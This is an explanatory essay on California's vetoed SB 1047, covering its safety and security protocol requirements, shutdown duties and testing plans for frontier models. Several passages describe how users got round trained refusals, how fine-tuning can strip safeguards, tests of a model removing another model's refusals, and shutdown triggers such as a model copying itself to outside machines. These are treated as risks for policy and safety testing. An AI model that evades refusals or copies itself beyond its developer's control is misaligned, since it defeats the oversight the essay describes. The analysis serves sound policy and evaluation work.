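# The written safety and security protocol in California's SB 1047

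## The bill and the developers it would have bound

Senate Bill 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill about the risk that very large AI models might cause catastrophes or help people cause them. It would have required the developers of such models to write a safety and security protocol before training began, follow it, and publish a redacted version. The protocol would have set out technical and organisational rules for managing a model's risks. Both houses of the Legislature passed the bill that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

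### From introduction to veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Its sponsors (in California, the outside groups that promote a bill) were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The analysis lists the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations among the opponents. By September, the supporters also included Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers, and the opponents also included Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*.

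*California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) reports that the Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May and the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August. The Senate then accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The Senate's 30 votes would have been enough, but the Assembly's 48 fell short of the 54 needed.

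LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions of the bill between March and August, so criticism from the spring may concern wording that was gone by autumn. The August amendments changed the protocol duty. Earlier drafts had proposed a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, which would have received every protocol in full, but Wiener dropped it. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund explained (Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*) that developers would instead publish their protocols and send them to the state Attorney General, with redactions, and would show the Attorney General the full text on request. The same amendments replaced a standard of "reasonable assurance" with one of "reasonable care". The enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), contains the final wording and went to the governor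 in September.

### Developers, covered models and derivatives

Most of the bill's duties fell on the developer of a covered model. A model trained from scratch was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps) and the computing power cost more than $100 million. The developer would have made a reasonable estimate of this cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, even if its own data centres were cheaper.

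Fine-tuning adjusts a trained model's internal parameters by exposing it to more data. It could also produce a covered model if the original model was covered and the fine-tuning used at least 3 x 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. For example, a firm that spent $12 million fine-tuning another company's covered model with 4 x 10^25 operations would have become the developer of a new covered model and owed a protocol of its own. If it had spent $2 million instead, it would not have counted as a developer.

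Few companies, perhaps none, would have qualified at the time. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) judged that existing large models probably fell below the computing threshold but that the next generation would meet it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) pointed out that, contrary to some critics' claims, the bill would not have covered startups and academics without enormous budgets. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the computing figures by regulation, while the dollar figures would have changed only with inflation. The bill did not require developers to be in California, and it defined them as individuals or nongovernmental organisations, which excluded governments.

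A covered model derivative is, roughly, a copy of a covered model, whether exact, combined with other software, or altered after training without reaching the fine-tuning threshold. The developer's duties would have extended to derivatives, so a company would have had to consider the versions other people might make of its model as well as the model it trained.

The item on fine-tuned copies appears to contain a drafting slip from the August amendments. It covers copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 x 10^25 operations at a cost that *exceeds* $10 million. Read literally, it excludes a copy that someone fine-tuned for $50,000, which can hardly have been intended. The June draft had no cost condition there, and the campaign's own *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model. The act also required that it be construed liberally,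 so a court would probably have applied the item to cheaper copies anyway.

### Critical harm, unreasonable risk and reasonable care

The bill was concerned with a narrow class of very bad outcomes, which it called critical harms. A covered model or a derivative had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, so a model that gave decisive help to a human attacker would count. The definition has four parts:

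- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
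- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill sets no number of deaths or injuries for "mass casualties". A harm does not count as critical if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere, if the model made no material contribution to the dangerous software it was part of, or if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model neither caused nor materially enabled the harm. The words "ordinary person" narrow the first exclusion considerably. Calvin gives the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into the makings of a bioweapon. The papers are public, but only a specialist could do much with them, so the resulting harm would still be a critical harm.

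The developer's central duty was to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defines neither "reasonable care" nor "unreasonable risk", which both come from negligence law. The campaign's summary defines the latter circularly, as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. California's standard jury instruction is a little clearer. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2024), a person is negligent if they do something that a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or fail to do something that such a person would do. The notes to the instruction quote the state's Supreme Court as saying that the amount of care must be commensurate with the risk, in light of all the circumstances. A company whose model might help someone kill thousands of people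 therefore has to take far more care than a cyclist to meet the same standard.

Brookings argued that developers already owe reasonable care under ordinary tort law, and that the bill largely clarified what that care means for frontier models. It also thought that "reasonable assurance", the standard Wiener gave up in August, had probably been more demanding, though with much less precedent behind it. Brookings seems right about the standard, but it understates how the bill would have changed the timing. A negligence suit for damages normally comes after someone has been harmed, and the court then decides what the defendant should have done. SB 1047 would have required the developer to write down, before training, what care it intended to take.

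### What was due before training

Section 22603(a) of the bill lists what a developer had to do before beginning to train a covered model. Several of its paragraphs concern the handling of the protocol: following it as written, keeping it, reviewing it every year, publishing it. Apart from those, the developer had four things to do:

1. Put in place reasonable cybersecurity protections against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification of the model, including by "advanced persistent threats", which are intruders with great expertise and resources.
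2. Build the capability to carry out a full shutdown promptly.
3. Implement a written and separate safety and security protocol.
4. Take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures against unreasonable risks of critical harm.

A full shutdown means stopping the training of the covered model and the operation of every copy and derivative that the developer controls. If a company had released a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) for anyone to download, the requirement would not have covered copies on other people's machines, because the company would not control them. Supporters of open models had worried that the duty would extend to such copies, and Brookings found some basis for the worry in the June draft, which applied the duty to "a covered model" without qualification. The final text added that the developer must control the model. A developer carrying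 out a shutdown would also have had to consider, as appropriate, the risk that it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

The protocol is one of the listed duties, and it is also the document in which the developer explains how it will meet the others. Of its nine required contents, item (F) is a detailed description of "how the developer will fulfill their obligations under this chapter". Item (G) is a similar description for the safeguards and requirements of section 22603, and item (H) describes the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown.

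The bill requires reasonable cybersecurity protections but specifies almost nothing about them. The protocol would have had to describe them, for example by stating who may copy the model's weights or how the company would detect an intruder. Similarly, the bill requires the capability to shut down a model, but the developer decides and records when it would use it. The campaign's *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* presents developers' freedom to choose their own methods as a virtue. That freedom also means that the regulated companies would have written much of the substance of the regime in their own documents.

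Item (F) covers more than the list above suggests, because "this chapter" means all of the new law on developers, including duties that arise only after training. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer also had to put safeguards in place and take reasonable care that people could trace the model's actions back to that model. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Later, it had to undergo yearly outside audits and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them. Read literally, item (F) calls for the developer to describe in detail, before the model exists, how it would meet all of these duties.

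To count as a protocol, the document also had to state that compliance with it was required in order to train, operate or possess the model, or to give outsiders access to it, so a set of aspirations or recommended practices would not have qualified.

### The veto message

In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's choice of models to regulate. He described the key question as whether the threshold for regulation should be based on cost and number of computations, or on a system's actual risks. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied stringent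 standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

Although Newsom vetoed the bill, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wrote, "Safety protocols must be adopted." He was open to California acting alone if it relied on empirical evidence and science, and his veto message did not criticise what the protocol had to contain.

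His point about small models has some force. Starting in 2027, the Government Operations Agency could have lowered the computing threshold but not the $100 million floor, so the bill would not have covered a dangerous model trained from scratch for less than that, even if its dangers became known. The complaint about deployment is weaker. If a model can significantly help someone make a biological weapon, it does not matter much whether its developer sold it for high-stakes decisions or for drafting emails. A duty that begins before training also cannot easily depend on uses the developer has not yet chosen.

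The Los Angeles Times reported that Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". Newsom turned to a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. California enacted a successor law, SB 53, that same year.

### The example developer

A hypothetical company, the example developer, illustrates when the duties would apply. It trains a single model from scratch, using more than 10^26 operations and computing power that costs $150 million by the bill's measure, so the model is covered. Training begins on 1 March 2025. The company releases the model on 1 November 2025 and withdraws it on 1 November 2027.

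The worked examples assume that Newsom had signed the bill and that it was in force from 1 January 2025, the date the ordinary rule would have given. Under Public.Law's *Government Code section 9600*, a law from a regular session takes effect on the first 1 January after 90 days from its enactment. If the bill had been enacted on 29 September, the 90 days would have ended on 28 December.

On these dates the example developer has two months under the new law before training starts, and its protocol must be in place by the end of February 2025. The bill has no transitional rule for duties that fall due before training, so it would have been unclear how those duties applied to a company already training a model on 1 January. The example model has been on the market for two months when, on 1 January 2026, the audit requirement begins and violations that cause harm or an imminent threat to public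 safety start to carry civil penalties. It is still on the market in 2027, when the agency's new computing thresholds could apply, and the examples assume it would remain covered.

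## What the protocol had to say

The example developer would have needed a protocol in place by the end of February 2025. In the enrolled bill, the version the California Legislature passed, section 22602(o) defines a safety and security protocol, and section 22603(a)(3) sets out nine requirements for it, lettered (A) to (I).

### The definition

Section 22602(o) defines a protocol as documented technical and organisational rules that meet two criteria. The developer must use them to manage the risks of developing and operating covered models and their derivatives "across their life cycle". They must also state that compliance is required to train, operate or possess the model, or to give outsiders access to it.

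The bill does not define "life cycle", but its mention of possession suggests that a model's life cycle continued after customers stopped using it. The example developer withdraws its model on 1 November 2027. If it kept the weights on a server afterwards, perhaps for research, it would still have possessed the model and had to follow the protocol. Deleting every copy would have been the clearest way to end that obligation.

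The definition also covers the risks a developer creates by causing or enabling the development of derivative models. A company that published its model's weights, or sold a service for fine-tuning the model, would have had to manage the risks from derivatives that users might make.

On its own, the definition excludes very little. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, imagines Meta submitting a protocol that consists of a joke about not caring for safety, plus a rule that the company must obey it. He thinks this would meet the definition but fail the nine content requirements. He is nearly right, but the first criterion in the definition is that the protocol be used to manage risks. That excludes the joke, as well as a serious document that no one on the staff ever opens.

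Section 22603 also requires the protocol to be "written and separate", without specifying what it must be separate from. This most likely means a stand-alone document rather than paragraphs scattered through security manuals and employment contracts. It might also mean a separate protocol for each model. That would fit the duty, which arises before the training of each covered model, and the retention period, which depends on how long that model stays available. Even so, a company could have used the same text for two models if it suited both.

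### Item (A): protections that amount to reasonable care

Item (A), the most important of the nine, required the protocol to specify protections and procedures that, "if successfully implemented", would meet the developer's central duty. That duty was to take reasonable care not to produce a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

One critical harm covered by the bill was an attack with a biological weapon that causes mass casualties. Any sufficiently capable model carries some risk of contributing to such an attack. The bill tolerated this risk unless it was unreasonable, and the developer had to take reasonable care to keep it within that limit. The protocol had to describe measures that would amount to reasonable care if the staff carried them out properly. Anyone judging a protocol under item (A) would therefore assume that everyone did what it required,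 and ask whether the developer would then have been careful enough. Whether the staff actually followed the protocol fell under a separate duty to implement it as written.

The bill does not list measures that would have been enough. The example developer might have limited the number of people who could copy the weights, tested for dangerous abilities at intervals during training, and paused the run if the results were worrying. It might also have added filters to block requests for help with weapons, and offered the model to a few customers before everyone else. Because the care owed grows with the risk, a company that expected its model to help a would-be poisoner about as much as a search engine does could have done less than one that expected its model to be an expert assistant in biology.

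The duty covered *producing* a dangerous model, so measures that applied only at release would have left the weights open to theft before then.

The words "if successfully implemented" are hard to apply to a protocol that relies on a single safeguard, such as training the model to refuse every request for help with a weapon. This would be an excellent protection if it worked perfectly, but in 2024 no developer could do it reliably, and users kept finding prompts that got round the refusals. On a generous reading, the protocol still passes because item (A) supposes success. A better reading is that a careful developer does not rely entirely on a safeguard that it has no good reason to expect to work, so a plan without any fallback falls short of reasonable care even on paper. The bill's requirement for an annual statement of compliance supports this reading. In that statement, the developer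 had to assess the risk that following the protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent critical harms, so the drafters evidently did not assume that following a protocol faithfully would make a model safe.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

In July 2024, item (A) instead required a protocol that, if followed, would provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This wording came from the June amendments, which appear in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The only definition of reasonable assurance in that text was that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

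Assurance concerns how the model will turn out, while care concerns what the developer does. Suppose that in February 2025 the best available tests for biological-weapons ability miss a fair number of dangerous models. The example developer plans to use these tests anyway, together with every precaution its competitors take. Under the July wording, a court would have had to decide whether this plan gave adequate grounds for confidence in the finished model. If the science of testing was too poor, perhaps no plan could have done so, and the company could not lawfully have started training. Under the final wording, the court would have had to decide whether a reasonably careful developer would have gone ahead with this plan. The company might well have won, since it planned to do everything that anyone in its position knew how to do.

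The company might also have lost, because reasonable care sometimes means not doing something at all. A careful driver whose brakes have failed stays at home rather than driving slowly. If the company had good reason to fear that its model could help kill thousands of people, and no way to find out whether it could, a court could have held that training the model at all was careless. The two standards therefore differ less than they seem to in the most alarming cases. They differ most where a danger is poorly understood and there is no particular sign of it.

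One argument for the change is that the developer had to write the protocol before the model existed. The California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar complaint about an exemption in the spring draft, which freed a model from most duties if its developer could give reasonable assurance that it lacked hazardous capabilities. The Chamber, as quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called this a "perpetual catch-22" because the developer had to train the model to test it, but could not train it before determining that it qualified. The committee removed the exemption but still required assurance in item (A). The complaint is weaker there, since the assurance could have rested on what the developer would do later, including stopping. Still, a developer can more easily promise to be careful than promise how a model it has not yet trained will turn out.

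Under either wording, the Attorney General would have had to bring a civil action, in which the plaintiff ordinarily has to prove a violation. The developer did not have to prove to the state that its model was safe. The July wording would have required the Attorney General to show that the plan did not justify enough confidence in the result, while the final wording would have required showing that the plan was careless. To decide whether a plan was careless, a court could have drawn on many earlier negligence cases, though none about training a frontier model.

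### Item (B): requirements that an outsider could check

Item (B) required the protocol to state its compliance requirements objectively, and in enough detail that the developer or a third party could "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. The June draft and the enrolled bill word this item identically, although item (A) changed between the two versions.

Suppose that the example developer is drafting its rules on access to the model's weights. It might first write:

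> The company will maintain strong security around the model's weights and will give access only to staff with an appropriate need.

An auditor who arrives in January 2026 can do little with this. The company thinks its security was strong and the need of each employee appropriate, and there is nothing in the clause to hold against that opinion. A clause that meets item (B) might be:

> No more than 25 named employees may hold credentials that allow them to copy the full weights. On the first working day of each month, the head of security reviews the list of names and signs a dated record of the review. The storage system logs every copy, and a security engineer checks each entry within 24 hours.

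Now the auditor can count the names, ask for the ten signed records from March to December 2025, and compare the log with the list. If the record for June is missing, the company has broken its protocol, however good its security was.

A rule can be easy to check and still be bad. A limit of 2,500 employees would be just as auditable as a limit of 25, and only item (A) could rule it out. Item (B) may even have encouraged looser requirements, because the developer had to follow the protocol as written and could fail to meet any number in it. A cautious lawyer might have advised a limit of 60 employees where the company expected to need 25, and a week to check the log where a day would normally be enough.

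The phrase "the developer or a third party" would have let a company argue that a clause satisfied item (B) even if only the company's own staff could check it. This would have been a poor strategy for a model on the market after 1 January 2026, when outside auditors would have begun assessing compliance with all of section 22603.

### Items (C) to (G): tests, duties and safeguards

Items (C) to (E) required a procedure for testing the model and its derivatives. The procedure had to cover the risks from later modifications and from using the model to modify or create other models.

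Item (F) required a detailed description of how the developer would fulfil every duty in the new chapter of the law, including those that protected whistleblowers. A developer had to notify its employees of their right to report violations, and to run an internal process through which they could report concerns anonymously and receive monthly updates. Read literally, item (F) therefore required a protocol about catastrophic risk to also explain how the developer would distribute these notices to its staff.

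The sensible way to satisfy item (F) would have been to list each duty with the person responsible, the method and the deadline. The example developer releases its model on 1 November 2025 and would owe the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days. Its protocol could state who gathers the evidence for the statement, what the chief technology officer reads before signing it, and that the developer will send it by 1 December. The bill does not specify how much detail "in detail" requires, here or in the other items that use the phrase.

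Item (G) required a description of how the developer "intends to implement the safeguards and requirements" of section 22603. Item (F) already covered this, because it applied to the whole chapter, including that section. In the spring draft, which the Assembly committee's analysis reproduces with its changes, the two items' predecessors covered different duties. The predecessor of item (F) covered four duties before training: cybersecurity, shutdown, following official guidance, and carrying out the protocol. The predecessor of item (G) covered the safeguards that a developer needed before release. Later amendments widened both references, and item (F) came to include everything in item (G).

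Item (G) makes most sense if it is still mainly about safeguards against misuse, such as filters on what users can ask, monitoring of accounts, or limits on who may fine-tune the model. The example developer might have written that it would sell access only through its own servers, with a filter on biology questions, and would not publish the weights if tests showed the model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. The company would have chosen the safeguards and the strength of the filter, subject to item (A).

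Item (G) uses "intends to implement" where item (F) uses "will fulfill," but the plans about safeguards in (G) were probably no less binding. The developer had to implement the protocol as written, so an intention in the document would have become an obligation. A company that wanted to stop using the filter would have had to amend the protocol first.

### Item (H): conditions for a full shutdown

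Item (H) required the protocol to describe in detail the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown. In the enrolled bill, a full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and its derivatives, whereas in the June draft stopping any one of them would have been enough. Under the enrolled bill, a company that halted a training run but kept selling the version it had already released would not have carried out a full shutdown. A protocol could have provided for smaller responses like this one, and a good protocol surely would have, but item (H) did not require it.

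The example developer might have committed to shutting everything down within four hours if the model began copying itself to outside machines, or if someone was using it to prepare a mass-casualty attack and blocking that person's account had not worked. The developer would also have needed to name the people who could order the shutdown, including at night.

The bill does not list events that trigger a shutdown. A company could have described a condition by writing that it would shut down only on a court's order. But it would have had trouble with item (A), because waiting for a court while a model helps with an attack is hardly reasonable care. Whatever the company's protocol contained, section 22603(c) would also have prohibited it from using a model, or making it available, if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

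Section 22603(c) did not apply to use exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation. The spring draft had barred developers from starting training if an unreasonable risk remained, but the June amendments removed that rule. In the final bill, a duty to stop a training run could have come only from the general duties of care or from the conditions the developer wrote under item (H). Item (H) could therefore have made the most practical difference during training.

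The duty to consider critical infrastructure during a shutdown is not among the nine items, but a developer could hardly have described its conditions for a shutdown properly without it. The term covers assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. If a hospital group used the example developer's model to schedule emergency staff, the protocol could list the group as a sensitive customer, give it a telephone number and an older system to fall back on, and schedule it to be disconnected last. The bill left the developer to weigh the danger of cutting off such a customer against the danger of waiting. An hour's delay might be harmless if the reason for the shutdown was a bad test result, but disastrous if the model was in the middle of a cyberattack.

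The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into the models themselves. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied with a simpler definition, under which a developer could put the capability into the hardware that trains or runs the model. The developer of an open model would not have had to build a shutdown capability into every downloaded copy.

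The exclusion of copies outside the developer's control would have left some cases unclear, since the bill does not define control. A developer plainly controls a copy it runs on rented cloud machines. Its control over a copy on a customer's own servers is less clear if a contract lets it order the customer to stop running it but the developer has no technical way to enforce the order.

For open models, thezvi points out that the exclusion solves the developer's legal problem but not the physical one, because nobody can shut such a model down if the world ever needs to. If the example developer had published its weights on 1 November 2025, item (H) would then have covered only the copies on its own machines. Any condition that depended on recalling the model would have had to apply before that date, as a reason not to publish.

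### Item (I): the procedure for changing the protocol

The last item, (I), required a detailed description of how the developer could modify the protocol. The procedure could have been strict, requiring written reasons from the head of safety and a board vote before anyone weakened a safeguard, or loose, letting the chief executive change any clause by email. Either would have satisfied the item if described in enough detail. The bill required no advance notice of a change and no state approval, though an amended protocol would still have had to meet item (A). The developer would have used this procedure in its yearly review.

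### How much the bill left to the developer

The bill would have given companies considerable freedom of method, which the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* presents as a virtue. None of the nine items sets a test score above which a company must not release its model, sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, or names a safeguard. Two companies with similar models could have written quite different protocols. One might have refused to release a model that gave a novice any measurable help in making a pathogen, while the other released it with a filter.

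The spring draft gave developers less freedom. It also required the protocol to meet "other criteria stated by the Frontier Model Division", the proposed regulator, which could therefore have added its own thresholds or safeguards. The June amendments removed this requirement, two months before Wiener dropped the regulator from the bill.

The bill limited what a company could write. It fixed the topics, so a protocol that ignored derivatives or shutdown would have been defective on its face. It also set a standard of reasonable care, and a developer does not decide for itself whether it has met that standard. thezvi writes that companies "get to determine what is reasonable", but also that the term ultimately means whatever judges and juries decide. The second statement is the better account of negligence law. The company would have decided first what its model required, but a court could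 have disagreed.

The practical value of that constraint is harder to judge. An official can check a numerical threshold by comparing the number in the protocol with the number in the law. Under item (A), by contrast, the Attorney General would have needed experts to persuade a court that a long technical document described too little care, in a field where experts disagree. An obviously empty protocol would have been easy to challenge, but a mediocre one would have been much harder.

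The Assembly committee had a different reason for thinking the bill undemanding. It said that the risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, and procedures that the developers "already claim to implement". If so, compliance would have been a small burden for the more careful companies, and the content requirements would mainly have held them to their claims and brought less careful companies up to the same level.

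### Industry practice and official guidance

Section 22603(i) referred developers to outside sources for help in applying the standard. When fulfilling their obligations, they had to consider industry best practices and applicable guidance from the federal government's AI Safety Institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards), California's Government Operations Agency, and "other reputable standard-setting organizations".

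In April the duty had been far stricter. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities had to *implement* all "covered guidance". This included guidance from NIST and the Frontier Model Division, the safety practices of comparable developers, and standards commonly recognised by experts in academia or the nonprofit sector. Experts recommend incompatible things, so a company could not implement them all. The June amendments instead required developers to consider guidance, and the final text added industry best practices to what they had to consider.

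The enrolled bill required a developer to consider NIST's guidance, but not to follow it. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) nonetheless described the new standard of reasonable care as including "adherence to NIST safety standards".

thezvi calls "shall consider" a weak standard, and reads the provision as making clear that such guidance counts towards what is reasonable. This seems the right way to take it. Suppose that NIST recommends testing a model again after every major update, and the example developer decides to test it twice a year. If its files contain a page explaining why the updates are too small to matter, it has considered the advice. If nobody at the company ever read the advice, it has breached section 22603(i), and it will also find it harder to argue that its testing plan was careful.

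The state's own guidance could have become the most specific. The Government Operations Agency had to issue it by 1 January 2027 and every year after, and it had to be consistent with the guidance of the two federal bodies. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which included a member from the AI industry and one from the open-source community, had to approve it. The guidance appears to have been voluntary, although it could include "more specific components of, or requirements under," the duties in section 22603. The section on this guidance also empowers the agency to issue "binding auditing requirements", but it uses only the word "guidance" where it deals with preventing critical harms. The campaign's summary also calls the guidance voluntary.

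It would have come late for the example developer, which begins training its model 22 months before the agency's deadline and begins selling it 14 months before the deadline. When writing its first protocol, the company would have had to rely on federal guidance, such as the risk management framework NIST published in January 2023, and on what it could learn of its competitors' practices.

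## The testing plan inside the protocol

Three of the protocol's nine required contents concern testing, so federal guidance and competitors' practice would have helped the example developer most with its tests. Item (C) required the protocol to identify a testing procedure for the model and its derivatives. Item (D) required a detailed description of how that procedure assessed the risks from post-training modifications, meaning any changes to a model's capabilities after training. Item (E) required a description of how the procedure addressed the possibility that someone would use the model to modify models or to create another covered model.

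### What the tests had to establish

In the text the California Legislature passed, item (C) calls for a procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether the model or its derivatives pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. Here too the standard was the developer's care, so a careless procedure would not have complied even if it happened to give the right answer.

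A test score alone does not show how large a risk is. Suppose the example developer's model answers 70% of a set of questions about laboratory work with viruses correctly. The risk depends on who can use the model and how much it adds to what they could do anyway. Because harm from information that is easy to find elsewhere does not count, a good test needs a comparison. The company might recruit 40 people without laboratory training and give them a harmless task that requires some of the same skills as making a pathogen. Twenty of them, chosen at random, get the model and the internet, and the other 20 get only the internet. If 9 people finish with the model and 2 without it, the model probably helped a good deal. If the same 11 people would have finished either way, chance would put 9 or more of them in the model's group only about 1.5% of the time.

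The company still has to judge what even this result implies about the risk of catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The paper sketches one that treats the risk as unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more. An experiment with 40 volunteers can't measure a probability that small, so the company has to argue from what the model can do to what people would do with it.

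Item (C) also uses the word "both" oddly. Read literally, it has the developer evaluate whether both the model and its derivatives pose an unreasonable risk, as if one dangerous version did not matter. The word appears to be left over from July, when the developer needed assurance that both the model and its derivatives were free of such a risk. A court would hardly have let a company ignore a dangerous derivative because the original was safe.

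### The bare model and the product

The testing procedure had to take safeguards into account "as appropriate". Suppose the company sends its model 200 requests for help with a biological weapon. The model gives useful help with 120 of them when it has no filter and its training to refuse has been removed, but with 4 in the version customers will use, which has both safeguards.

The figure of 4 is roughly what a casual customer could get, but a determined one would rephrase the requests until something worked. A fair test of the product therefore needs skilled people who spend days trying to get round the filter. The figure of 120 is closer to what a thief would get by copying the weights. Everyone would get the same if the company published the weights, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals and run it without the filter.

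The bill does not explain "as appropriate", but the sensible reading is that a developer could count a safeguard only to the extent that it would stay in place. A company that sold access through its own servers could have counted its filter, with some allowance for theft of the weights, while one that published its weights could have counted very little. Item (D) supports this reading, because the bill's definition of a post-training modification includes removing safeguards against misuse. A developer that tested only the finished product would have had nothing to write under that item about the model without its safeguards.

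The company would also have needed to test the bare model because section 22603(b)(1) would have required it to assess, before release, whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. That provision does not mention safeguards. Finding that the model had this capability would not by itself have barred its release, so the company could have reported that the model was dangerous and then argued that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. If it had tested only the product, neither the company nor anyone checking its work could have told how much the product's safety depended on the filter.

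### Changes after training

Post-training modifications include fine-tuning, giving the model tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software. No company can test every combination, so the hard part of item (D) would have been deciding which changes to try and how much effort to put into them.

The bill's fine-tuning threshold made the range of changes very wide. If the example developer's $150 million paid for only slightly more than 10^26 operations, reaching the threshold of 3 x 10^25 would have cost about $45 million at the same price. An outsider could then have spent $40 million fine-tuning the developer's model, and the result would still have been a derivative of it.

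In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across a range like this. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures that put the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI had reported that its models began to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one part in 65 million of the original data. The comparison is loose, because a model can change its tone after 100 examples without learning any virology. But removing a refusal is also a change in behaviour, and judging by the committee's figures, it might take very little computing power.

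The company could have tested the cheap changes thoroughly by training one copy of the model to stop refusing requests, fine-tuning another on specialist papers, and connecting a third to laboratory or hacking software. Reasonable care would not have required it to spend $45 million imitating a rich attacker, but it would have had to explain why it expected more expensive changes to add little, or why few people would make them. For a model that ran only on the company's servers, that explanation would have included controls on fine-tuning.

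An earlier version of the bill, dated 5 June, gave developers less choice. It required them to describe how their tests incorporated modifications by third-party experts trying to demonstrate dangerous abilities, and to include a reasonable safety margin so that a model close to a hazardous capability would not pass. Neither requirement was in the July text. The final bill let developers use their own staff and decide how hard those staff should try to demonstrate dangerous abilities, subject to the general standard of care. This was a loss, because a developer that hopes to release its model has a reason not to try very hard.

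### Models that change or create models

Item (E) concerned a model's usefulness in AI development. An attacker who does not know how to fine-tune a model might ask the example developer's model to write the training program, produce the training examples and correct mistakes. A model might also do this work with little human direction, for instance as a programming assistant inside the company that made it. The item covered both cases because it did not specify who had to be using the model.

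A test could give the model a small group of processors, a copy of a weaker model that refuses dangerous requests, and 48 hours to remove the refusals. The company would compare the model's success with a skilled engineer's in the same time. To test whether the model could help create new models, the company could measure how much it speeds up the design and running of small training experiments. The results may not hold for a training run that costs more than $100 million, but in February 2025 the company could not realistically have promised to test on a run of that size.

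Item (E) covered only uses that "may cause or materially enable a critical harm", so it excluded ordinary help with programming. It also left out using the model to build a small, cheap toxin-designing system from scratch. That is not a post-training modification, which by definition changes a covered model or derivative, and it does not create another covered model, the only other use the item named. Item (C) would still have applied if the help posed an unreasonable risk of a critical harm, but a company that worked through the items one at a time could easily have overlooked this case.

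### What moved from the plan to the records

In the July 2024 version of the bill, item (C) required the protocol to identify specific tests and the results that would be sufficient to provide reasonable assurance about the model and its derivatives. A separate item required enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. The developer would have had to supply all of this before training began. Some news coverage did not reflect the later changes. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* still described the protocol in terms of reasonable assurance after the bill had passed.

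The August amendments replaced the specific tests with a "testing procedure" and moved the requirement for replicable detail to section 22603(b)(2). Before releasing its model, the developer had to record, "as and when reasonably possible", the specific tests and results used in its assessment, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. The example developer could therefore have begun training in March with a general description of its tests and completed the detailed record by the end of October.

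The final bill did not require companies to state anywhere which test results would count as sufficient. Under the July wording, a company might have written that it would not release the model without further safeguards if at least 4 more volunteers finished the task with the model's help than without it. If the difference was 7, the company would have had to add the safeguards or openly amend its protocol. Under the final wording, it could have seen the 7 before deciding what number was worrying. Companies under pressure to release a model are likely to find reasons why a bad result is acceptable, so this change matters more than the loss of detail about the tests.

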